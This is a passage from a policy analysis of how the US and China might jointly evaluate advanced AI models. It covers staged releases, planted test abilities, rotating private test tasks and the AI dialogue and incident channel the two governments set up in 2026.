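*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust as an obstacle to cooperation and mentions accusations of AI theft. An evaluator with extensive access to an unreleased model could distil it into a competing one. Query limits would make this harder but would also prevent evaluators from running the long tests that bring out a model's best performance.

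A staged release might be easier to accept. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before wider access began. Z.ai released the full weights only after safety evaluations. A developer could include a foreign institute among such partners and give it a fixed period to run its own tests.

Both sides could also test models that a third party had trained to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, such as detailed knowledge of an invented pathogen. The third party would know that each model had the ability, so it could count joint misses directly. With 100 such models and the miss rates used earlier, independent evaluators would jointly miss about four, and evaluators with the shared gap would miss about 15. If they missed nine or more, the shared gap would be the better explanation. The chance of drawing the wrong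 conclusion would be about 2%, whether or not the evaluators shared the gap. A planted ability might be easier or harder to find than one learned in ordinary training, so the count would be only a rough guide to real dangers.

### Replacing worn-out tests

Any of these designs would need new tasks over time, because models eventually score near the maximum even on secret tests. Evaluators could replace a third of the private tasks every year, so that no task stayed in use for more than three years. The remaining two thirds would let them compare one year's scores with the next. They would publish most of the retired tasks so that outsiders could audit them, but these audits would come only after the results had influenced decisions.

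Rotation limits training contamination and helps a test keep up with better models. It fills gaps in coverage only if the people writing the new tasks consider different threats. A fixed timetable may also be too slow. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. Evaluators could similarly replace a task early once most leading models pass it.

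Evaluators would have to keep building new tests, and realistic ones can take a lot of work. Zero Energy, for example, took months to build. Publishing tests is also riskier in some fields than in others. A retired hacking task may become fairly harmless once software companies have fixed the flaw it uses, but a question about making a pathogen more dangerous could remain sensitive for decades. Evaluators would have to keep such questions secret and let a few trusted specialists audit them.

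### Contact between the two governments

American and Chinese officials began to discuss some of this in 2026, but their public agreements are much less specific than the designs above. In September they held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

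In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the summit in Shenzhen the following week, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent afterwards described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, not on testing (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

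Exchanging best practices is probably the easiest form of cooperation to accept, since neither side has to hand over tasks or models. It could correct simple errors, such as stopping a hacking test after 15 rounds. It could also make the two sides' methods more alike, so they would benefit from discussing what their tests missed as well as how they ran them.

The incident channel could help reveal risks that both countries' evaluators had missed if it carried reports of serious harm from models both countries had judged safe. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Evaluators could learn from an alert only if officials told them the details, including which model was involved and what it had done.
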